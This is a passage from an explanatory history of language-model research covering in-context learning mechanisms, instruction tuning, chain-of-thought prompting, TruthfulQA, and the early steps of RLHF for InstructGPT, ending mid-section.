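Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT (an open family from Meta) on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as they added parameters or examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, at 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with both model size and number of examples. With just 16 examples that used numbers as labels, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT matched their accuracy with ordinary labels. They noted that Min's team had mostly used models of 13 billion parameters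 or fewer with 16 examples, a setting where the accuracy gap between correct and random labels is small.

The largest GPT-3 could thus learn an arbitrary label but not overrule a familiar one, which suggests that overruling is harder. A model can still be influenced by flipped labels without fully following them. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipping the labels usually made predictions significantly worse across the models it tested, including LLaMA and Falcon, when the models could do the task at all.

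*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the two abilities during pretraining and found that they competed, and that models with stronger competition did worse at in-context learning.

Pan's team cautioned that task learning might be an advanced kind of recognition. A model that matches "0" to bad reviews may be connecting a new label to an idea of bad reviews that it already had. Accuracy scores can't rule this out, so the next step is to look at how models make the match.

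### Induction heads

A Transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the later token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each earlier token. It then copies value vectors, mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue repeated sequences. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token:

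1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The vector for "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer looks for a token that came after an earlier "cat". Its query matches the key at "sat". This second head is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "sat", which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

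Repeated after each new word, the same steps predict "on", then "the", then "mat". The rule works for any tokens, including nonsense, because it depends only on their order in the prompt. It requires one attention head to use another's output, so a standard one-layer model can't carry it out.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap grew suddenly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the models' predictions changed as expected if these heads were responsible. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better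 at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Two interventions strengthen the case. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token, and the sudden improvement then appeared in one-layer models as well. They also switched off heads in small models and found that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning in those built from attention alone. They had no such tests for large models, where the evidence is only that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, judged from as few as 15 snapshots of training. Some other change, such as the model first learning to combine layers, could have produced both.

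Their measure is also a poor fit for few-shot prompting, because the gap of 0.4 was about the same in models of many sizes, whereas GPT-3's few-shot scores grew much higher with size. Literal copying also can't explain how a model translates. If a prompt contains "bread => pain" and "window => fenêtre" and ends with "cheese =>", copying what followed an earlier arrow gives "pain" or "fenêtre", which are both wrong. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that induction heads also match tokens that are only similar in meaning or role, and they found heads in larger models that appeared to do so.

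### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a different set of heads that carry a summary of the task. To find them in GPT-J, they first ran the model on many few-shot prompts for one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which made correct answers less likely. Finally, they put each head's recorded average back in turn and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Adding up the average outputs of the ten most effective heads gives what they called the function vector:

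$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a^{\,t}$$

Here A is the set of chosen heads and the bar denotes each head's average output on task t.

When the team added this vector inside GPT-J while it processed a prompt with no examples, accuracy on six simple tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The team counted only questions that the models got right with ten examples, so the figures measure how much of the examples' effect the vector can reproduce. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. After the words "When I think of the word", a test word and "it usually means", GPT-J continued with the opposite 68% of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

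Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers a process the remaining layers have to carry out. This fits task recognition well, because the vector indicates that the task is to give an opposite, while the opposites themselves have to come from the model's parameters.

Researchers then disagreed about which heads few-shot prompting depends on. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, switched off a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. On language tasks, few-shot prompts then worked barely better than zero-shot prompts, and on abstract patterns the models did little better than guessing. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that heads that contribute strongly to function vectors often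 behave somewhat like induction heads, so switching off one kind can also switch off some of the other.

To separate them, Yin and Steinhardt took 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and switched off induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, losing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as losing random heads. Losing function-vector heads hurt it badly, and more so in larger models. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though less clearly as size increased. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using the term "in-context learning" for two different measurements.

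Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, and none had changed in the other direction. They suggested that induction heads, which are simpler, may help the model develop function-vector heads, but no one tested this by removing induction heads during training.

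Models still need induction heads to continue a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than it had with them.

### How several examples combine

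A function vector from a prompt with several examples is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, mainly using Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They got a vector for each example by blocking attention to the others. A weighted sum of these vectors accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vector on average, and had most of the same effect when added to a prompt without examples.

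The weight each example gets depends on how informative it is. If the task is to capitalise words, "Apple => Apple" could also mean copying, while "apple => Apple" rules copying out. In prompts that mixed the two kinds, the function-vector heads gave more attention to the unambiguous examples, and this preference was stronger when the examples could influence one another. In ordinary prompts, the heads mostly favoured the latest examples. The Bayesian account would also give little weight to an example that fits both tasks, but that doesn't prove that the model computes probabilities of tasks.

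Examples can also strengthen a computation that is already present but does not yet produce good answers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gave models patterns of three arbitrary tokens to complete. Gemma 2 needed up to ten examples to do this well, but the relevant attention heads were already working when it had fewer.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn labels like "foo" and "bar" from a prompt. If the prompt labels unpleasant experiences "bar" and pleasant ones "foo", attention heads in the middle layers add each example's class to the vector at its label. The vector at "bar" then holds both the label and the fact that it followed something unpleasant. For a new sentence, heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored classes and copy the matching label.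 They work like induction heads that match on meaning instead of on identical tokens.

As a check, Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with another of the same class and length, and the answer hardly changed. When they used a sentence from the other class but kept the label, the answer changed a great deal. This supports the suspicion Pan's team raised. The model learns from the prompt that "bar" goes with unpleasant things, but it can already tell unpleasant from pleasant.

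### When the labels already mean something

Gao and Gao also measured how far a model follows the examples when they contradict the meaning of the labels. They used the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, counted in favour of the label that the examples support. It has one part, R, that follows the examples and another, P, that follows the words' meaning. With ordinary labels the parts add up, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

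$$m_{\text{ordinary}}=R+P,\qquad m_{\text{flipped}}=R-P$$

In Qwen3-4B, R was about 2.9 and P about 2.5. With ordinary labels they added up to 5.4, or odds of more than 200 to 1 for the right label. With flipped labels they nearly cancelled, leaving about 0.3, or odds of about 1.4 to 1, so the model was close to guessing. This gives a mechanical reason for the earlier finding that flipped labels bring some models down to chance.

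The part that follows word meaning comes mostly from outside the circuit that retrieves labels from the prompt. Gao and Gao also identified "brake" heads, which work against the label that the model saw last. Across four sizes of one model family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the brake heads suppressed word meaning more strongly in the models that followed flipped labels more. This may partly explain why size matters, but four models from one family are too few to establish that.

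Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks written out as instructions, also changes how a model uses the examples in its prompt. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the plain model of the same size by 9.6 points, nearly matching the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. But no Flan-PaLM model followed flipped labels more often than chance. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning new labels but also more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

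### When examples are still worth giving

Most users now work with models that follow instructions, so examples are no longer the usual way to convey a task. Min and colleagues had already suspected that instructions and examples work in largely the same way, by prompting the model to use an ability it has. If so, examples add little when a sentence can specify the task, as with translating a word into French or naming a capital city.

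Examples should help more when the user wants something that the model can't guess. A company might sort complaints into categories "K2" and "K7" by an unwritten rule, and a few sorted complaints may convey that rule better than an attempt to describe it. The Flan-PaLM results support this, because the tuned models still learned arbitrary labels from examples, and did so better than the untuned ones. Gao and Gao likewise found that the base model's label-retrieving heads still retrieved labels after instruction tuning. Examples can also show a layout, a tone or, in chain-of-thought prompts, the steps of a worked solution.

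The experiments suggest some ways to write such prompts, though much of the evidence on mechanisms comes from models with only a few billion parameters. An example that fits several rules does little to identify the right one, so borderline cases are worth including. If a category's name suggests the wrong meaning, a neutral code may work better, because the examples then don't conflict with what the model learned about the name in pretraining.

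## Instruction tuning and step-by-step prompts, 2021–2022

GPT-3 usually did better with examples than with an instruction alone, which was inconvenient for users who didn't want to write examples. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found two ways to raise zero-shot scores without building a larger model. One was to briefly train the model further on tasks written as instructions. The other was to change only the prompt, so that the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered.

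### FLAN: datasets rewritten as instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suspected that GPT-3 struggled without examples because instructions look unlike most of its pretraining data. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and collected 62 existing datasets. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn an entry into an instruction and an answer. One template might turn a film review labelled "negative" into a question about whether the review is favourable, while another might turn it into a request to write an unfavourable review. When a question had a fixed set of answers, they listed the answers in the prompt, because the model might otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which could leave "no" as the most likely single answer.

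The team then trained the model to produce the answers, which took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining. This method is called instruction tuning, and the team named the resulting model FLAN.

A fair zero-shot test needs tasks that the model was not trained on. The team sorted the datasets into 12 types, such as translation and reading comprehension. To test one type, they tuned a copy of the model on the others. They also left out paraphrasing tasks when testing whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, because the two kinds of task are so similar.

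With the best template for each dataset, chosen on separate data, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. The table gives FLAN's average over all templates, which is closer to what an ordinary user would get. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, except for translation.

| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot |
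|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 25.2 |
| Is a film review favourable? (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 71.6 |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | – |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (ANLI, round 2) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 | 35.4 |
| Choosing the end of a story (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 83.2 |

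On the first four tasks, FLAN did about as well without examples as the base model did with up to ten. The base model could already translate and answer quiz questions, but it rarely did so when the prompt had no examples. Tuning therefore probably helped on these tasks mostly by teaching the model to recognise the task from an instruction alone. The base model's zero-shot scores may also be unfairly low, because the team used prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3. On ANLI and StoryCloze, FLAN also beat the base model's few-shot scores, so tuning did more than make up for the missing examples.

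Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already amount to finishing a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. On Winogrande, where the model works out what a word refers to, FLAN averaged 67.3%, against 68.3% for the base model. Wei and colleagues explained that an instruction is largely redundant when the task is the same as predicting the next words.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks was enough. One version of the model was trained on inputs and answers alone, and another on inputs labelled with the name of the dataset. Both did much worse than FLAN on the held-out tasks. Adding more types of task to the training generally helped, and the gains had not levelled off at seven types, the most tested in that experiment.

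### A size limit that did not hold for T0

Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on models of five sizes. It raised scores on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general. A reader could have concluded that instruction tuning only works above some size between 8 and 68 billion parameters.

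A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) published contrary evidence from T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They suspected that GPT-3 got much of its zero-shot ability from web pages that contain explicit tasks, such as lists of trivia questions with answers. If so, training a smaller model deliberately on many tasks might produce the same ability.

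The T0 team asked other researchers to write prompts, with guidelines that encouraged variety, and 36 people contributed. One prompt for detecting paraphrases presents the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. The team held four types of task out of training at once: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing a passage, and telling apart the senses of a word. They also avoided training T0 on any dataset that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3.

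T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger. If anything, the comparison disadvantaged T0, because its score was the median over all the prompts for a dataset, while GPT-3's came from a single prompt that OpenAI had probably tuned. Tuning also improved a 3-billion-parameter version of T0, which was less than half the size of the largest model that FLAN's tuning had harmed.

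Sanh and colleagues pointed to two differences that might explain the conflict:

- T0 used an encoder-decoder network, in which one part reads the input and another writes the answer. Its pretraining had consisted mostly of filling in missing pieces of text, whereas LaMDA-PT had only learned to continue text from left to right.
- T0's prompts were more varied. Adding prompts for each dataset improved T0's typical score and usually made it less sensitive to wording, while extra templates had made almost no difference to FLAN.

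They did not test these explanations separately, so the cause remains uncertain. Still, the result shows that the limit applied to one kind of model and one set of training data, and that instruction tuning in general does not require tens of billions of parameters. In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google instruction-tuned PaLM to make Flan-PaLM, and even the 8-billion-parameter version beat plain PaLM of the same size on the "foo" and "bar" labels. PaLM also reads from left to right, so that design alone does not stop a model of this size from benefiting. But the label test measured learning from examples, so it is only indirect evidence about following instructions for new tasks.

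FLAN and T0 were trained mostly on research datasets, and in 2022 testers preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT to those of models tuned on such data. Training a model to follow instructions did not make it good at problems with several steps. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, solved only 10.4% of the mathematical word problems in the GSM8K benchmark when asked for the answer directly.

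### One word problem, with and without the working

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, raised such scores by changing the examples in the prompt. In one of their problems, the model has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

An ordinary few-shot prompt first shows a similar problem with its answer. In this case, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so the answer is 11. Given this example and then the cafeteria problem, the model wrongly answered 27.

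The chain-of-thought prompt was the same except that the example included the working: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model now wrote out working of its own:

1. The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3.
2. It bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9.
3. The answer is 9.

The words a model has just written become part of the text it predicts from. If it writes out the working, the 3 is already in the text when it reaches the second calculation, so only 3 + 6 is left. Otherwise, it must do both calculations before it writes the number after "The answer is". Writing out the working also lets the model use more steps, and therefore more computation, on longer problems.

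Wei and colleagues tested several altered prompts on GSM8K using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and showed that extra computation alone did not explain the gain.

| What the model wrote | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | 6.5 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 |
| The answer, then the working | 6.1 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 |
| The working in words, then the answer | 14.3 |

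The dots gave the model more tokens to process but no useful information. Reasoning written after the answer could not affect it. An equation helped on easier problems, but many GSM8K questions are hard to translate into one in a single step. In one question, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in 20 minutes and 25% more points in the next 20. When the model wrote only an equation, it used 25% of the 20 minutes instead of 25% of the 4 points, and answered 6. When it worked in words, it correctly calculated 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

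### Results by model size

The next table compares answers alone with chains of thought on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. The researchers used the same eight worked examples, which they wrote themselves, for both problem sets. The GPT-3 models are OpenAI's instruction-following versions, and their sizes are presumed.

| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, chain of thought | MultiArith, answer only | MultiArith, chain of thought |
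|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

Given eight examples, the largest PaLM narrowly beat the previous GSM8K record of 55%. OpenAI had set that record with a GPT-3 fine-tuned on similar problems and combined with a separate checker of its answers.

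Chains of thought improved some scores in models smaller than the roughly 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues concluded were necessary. PaLM's score on GSM8K tripled at 62 billion parameters, and its score on MultiArith nearly quadrupled at 8 billion. Within the GPT-3 family, the largest model had also trained on more recent instruction data than the smaller ones, so size may not account for the whole jump in performance. The size at which chains of thought start to help seems to depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems, and researchers still dispute whether such thresholds are real.

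Small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense, and some never gave a final answer that could be scored. The team also read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out a step in 18. For instance, when asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6. The largest PaLM converted the feet to inches first and got 8. It also avoided many of the other mistakes.

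Chains of thought did not help on every task. On math problems that need a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without them. On a set of commonsense questions, the largest GPT-3's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5% when it was prompted to use them.

The team checked 50 correct answers and found that only one or two came from faulty reasoning. They warned that faulty reasoning is much more likely to produce a correct answer on multiple-choice questions, where a model can easily guess correctly. They also left open whether the written steps fully reflect the network's computation.

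### "Let's think step by step"

Worked examples take effort to write, and they show the model what method to use. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that large models can often reason step by step without them. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its working. They then gave the model the question and that working, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from what it wrote next.

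The table gives the results for text-davinci-002, with no examples in either column.

| Task | Answer only | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems (MultiArith) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| Harder word problems (GSM8K) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Is a coin still heads up after several people may have flipped it? | 12.8 | 91.4 |
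| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The added sentence raised accuracy on MultiArith far more than eight examples without working, which raised it only to 33.8%. Eight examples with working did better than the sentence, raising accuracy to 93.0%, but they had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues took worked examples from a set of commonsense questions instead, accuracy on MultiArith was 27.0%.

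Wording mattered a good deal when the team tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, "Let's think" 57.5% and "The answer is after the proof." 45.7%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing, so the gain did not come from extra text alone.

The original GPT-3 and PaLM also improved, so the effect did not depend on instruction tuning. Small models gained little or nothing. With no change to its parameters, the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 43.0% with the added sentence, and to 70.1% when the model produced many chains of thought for each question and the most common answer counted.

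### What a low score can show

Before these results, a tester who saw text-davinci-002 solve 17.7% of the problems in MultiArith might have reported that it could not do arithmetic in several steps. As with GPT-2 on LAMBADA, the score belonged to the model and the prompt together. If θ stands for the model's parameters and π for a prompt, then

$$\max_{\pi\,\in\,\text{prompts tried}}\text{accuracy}(\theta,\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\text{all }\pi}\text{accuracy}(\theta,\pi).$$

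A test measures how well a model performs with a particular prompt, so a low score doesn't establish that the model cannot do the task. Wei and colleagues similarly wrote that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what large models can do.

The gap between two scores sometimes has nothing to do with reasoning. On the coin problem, guessing would give about 50%, so the score of 12.8% without working suggests that the answers often weren't in a usable form. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asked for the final answer, the score without working rose to 53.8%, and the score with working was 87.8%. By that comparison, the step-by-step sentence added 34 points instead of 79. T0's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues deleted the instruction from the prompt. They also gave GPT-3 ten wordings of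 a test of whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with OpenAI's original wording and close to chance with the other nine.

Whether a model fails can also depend on who writes the prompt. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, and two of them could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked. A third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

A low score does not always hide an ability. The smaller GPT-3 models stayed near zero on word problems with and without worked examples, and each serious but failed attempt to draw out an ability makes it more likely that the model lacks it. Prompts can also make a model look more capable than it is. When the coin and last-letter tests included worked examples, these contained the complete method, so the model only had to repeat it with new names. Trying many prompts on the same questions and reporting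 the best score also overstates the model's ability.

Two years after OpenAI described GPT-3, Kojima and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the prompt greatly improved its results on word problems. Nobody had changed the model in the meantime. When people are deciding whether a model is safe to release, a claim that it cannot do something therefore has to come with an account of how hard the testers tried. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their working step by step without being asked.

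## Training on human preferences, 2021–2023

Better prompts helped GPT-3 with word problems, but people who used it for everyday writing complained that it made up facts, ignored instructions and repeated popular myths. Ouyang and colleagues picked out some examples. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that socks taste of the essence of enlightenment.

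Responses like these could plausibly appear on a web page, which is all that pretraining rewards. From 2021, several teams tried to change the reward by training large general-purpose models on people's judgements of their answers.

### Falsehoods that became more common with size

Some of GPT-3's mistakes should disappear as models grow. For example, it answered 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) expected other mistakes, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, to become more common because larger models are better at predicting text that repeats popular myths. They called these errors imitative falsehoods.

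To measure them, the team wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because "I have no comment" passed this test, the team also recorded whether each answer was informative. The table shows how GPT-3's answers were divided, in per cent. A few answers were neither truthful nor informative.

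| Parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False but informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14 | 23 | 59 |
| 1.3 billion | 19 | 13 | 67 |
| 6.7 billion | 19 | 4 | 76 |
| 175 billion | 18 | 2 | 79 |

Overall truthfulness fell from 37% to 20%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall. The larger models were less truthful mostly because they gave false answers where the smaller ones gave empty ones. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model wrote "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The second answer is worse because someone might believe it, but the first gives no information.

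Lin and colleagues had used the largest GPT-3 to select more than half of the questions, which might have made them unfair to it. On the rest, it was still less truthful than the smallest model, although slightly more truthful than the 6.7-billion-parameter one. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, an open family not used in the selection, fell from 44% truthful at 125 million parameters to 27% at 6 billion. The team also ruled out odd phrasing as the explanation by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, on which larger models did better.

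A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3's share of true answers to 58%, mostly through non-committal answers, and only 21% were both true and informative. A person gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. The person had the advantage of being able to look things up online, but WebGPT, a later version of GPT-3 that could search the web, also remained far behind.

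The downward trend did not last: on a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest models from Anthropic and DeepMind, along with OpenAI's InstructGPT, did better than somewhat smaller models in the same families. DeepMind had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for quality, OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if a prompt full of good examples preceded every question. Without this extra training, Anthropic's models also became less truthful as they grew. The early result therefore describes models trained almost entirely to imitate web text. Lin and colleagues had suggested that changing the training objective was more promising than increasing size alone.

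### A long prompt as a first method

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced Anthropic's extra training in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They thought most alignment research had dealt with specialised systems, isolated sub-problems or theory because, until recently, nobody had a capable general-purpose model to study. Now researchers could try to make one helpful, honest and harmless, and find out which methods worked. A general model can also fail in many more ways than a narrow one, so testing it reveals more of what remains unsolved. The team expected extremely capable systems to pose different problems, but wanted a working baseline on current systems first. If the attempt kept failing, they thought, that would be a reason for more caution about building larger models.

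Their simplest method was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. On about 200 questions that the team wrote, each with a better and a worse response, models with the prompt chose the better response more often, and their accuracy rose more with size. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but less with it.

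A prompt that long takes up space in the context window and costs computation every time. Askell and colleagues avoided this with context distillation, which trains a model to respond without the prompt as it would have responded with it. If C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the one in training, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=D_{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),\qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_X p(X)\ln\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}.$$

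The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Context distillation differs from fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text. If a prompt counts from 1 to 63, a model given that prompt predicts 64 next, and distillation would preserve that prediction. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that texts tend to look like the list, so it predicts that a text will start counting from 1. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, though people who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

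An alignment tax is the performance a model loses through alignment training. Askell and colleagues measured it directly by testing each model with and without the prompt. On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made small models noticeably worse, perhaps by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word, the loss was small but did not clearly shrink with model size. As the team acknowledged, neither result shows how much performance models would lose with stronger methods.

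They did not expect prompting to be enough, because it is hard for a model to learn honesty about its own abilities by imitating honest assistants with different abilities. For instance, it may imply that it can book a flight because the assistants in its training data could.

### Ranking answers instead of imitating them

Askell and colleagues compared two ways of training on pairs of better and worse texts. In imitation learning, the model trains only on the better text, learning to predict it. In preference modelling, the model scores each text, and training raises the better text's score relative to the other's. They then measured how often each model picked the better text from a new pair.

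Preference modelling did much better than imitation on tasks where quality came in many grades, such as summarising forum posts, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The two did about equally well when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails. The difference makes sense because someone who wants a model to imitate good summaries must either keep only the very best, which leaves little data, or include mediocre ones, which the model learns to copy. Training on comparisons can use summaries of every quality. Helpfulness is also a matter of degree, so the finding was encouraging for anyone who hoped to train models on human preferences.

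Human comparisons are expensive, and the team found a way to use fewer of them. They first trained the model on millions of comparisons already available online, such as more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia pages before and after someone removed vandalism. They then trained it on a small final set. When that set had only 500 pairs, the first stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones.

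In the same experiments, contractors' ratings of the prompted models rose steadily from 197 million parameters to 13 billion, then barely changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two largest models were equally good. They suspected that contractors with little instruction and a reason to finish quickly could not tell the two models apart.

### InstructGPT in three steps

Researchers had first used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to almost anything a user might ask GPT-3 to do. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they called labellers, after a screening test that included recognising offensive or sensitive text. The training had three steps:

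1. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. The labellers also wrote most of these prompts, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions at the time.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36. A separate model with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, trained on these pairs to predict which answer people would prefer.
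3. The model from step 1 wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step required no new human judgements.

The team made models of three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and named them InstructGPT.

### From comparisons to a reward

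A labeller's ranking contains no scores, so the reward model has to infer them. It does so with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so 73% of people should prefer the first answer. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. If y_w is the answer that the labeller preferred and y_l the other one, the reward model's loss on the pair is

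$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the answer with reward 2, and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other. A surprising choice therefore changes the reward model more.

Step 3 then looks for a model π that earns high rewards without moving far from the model it started as, π_ref:

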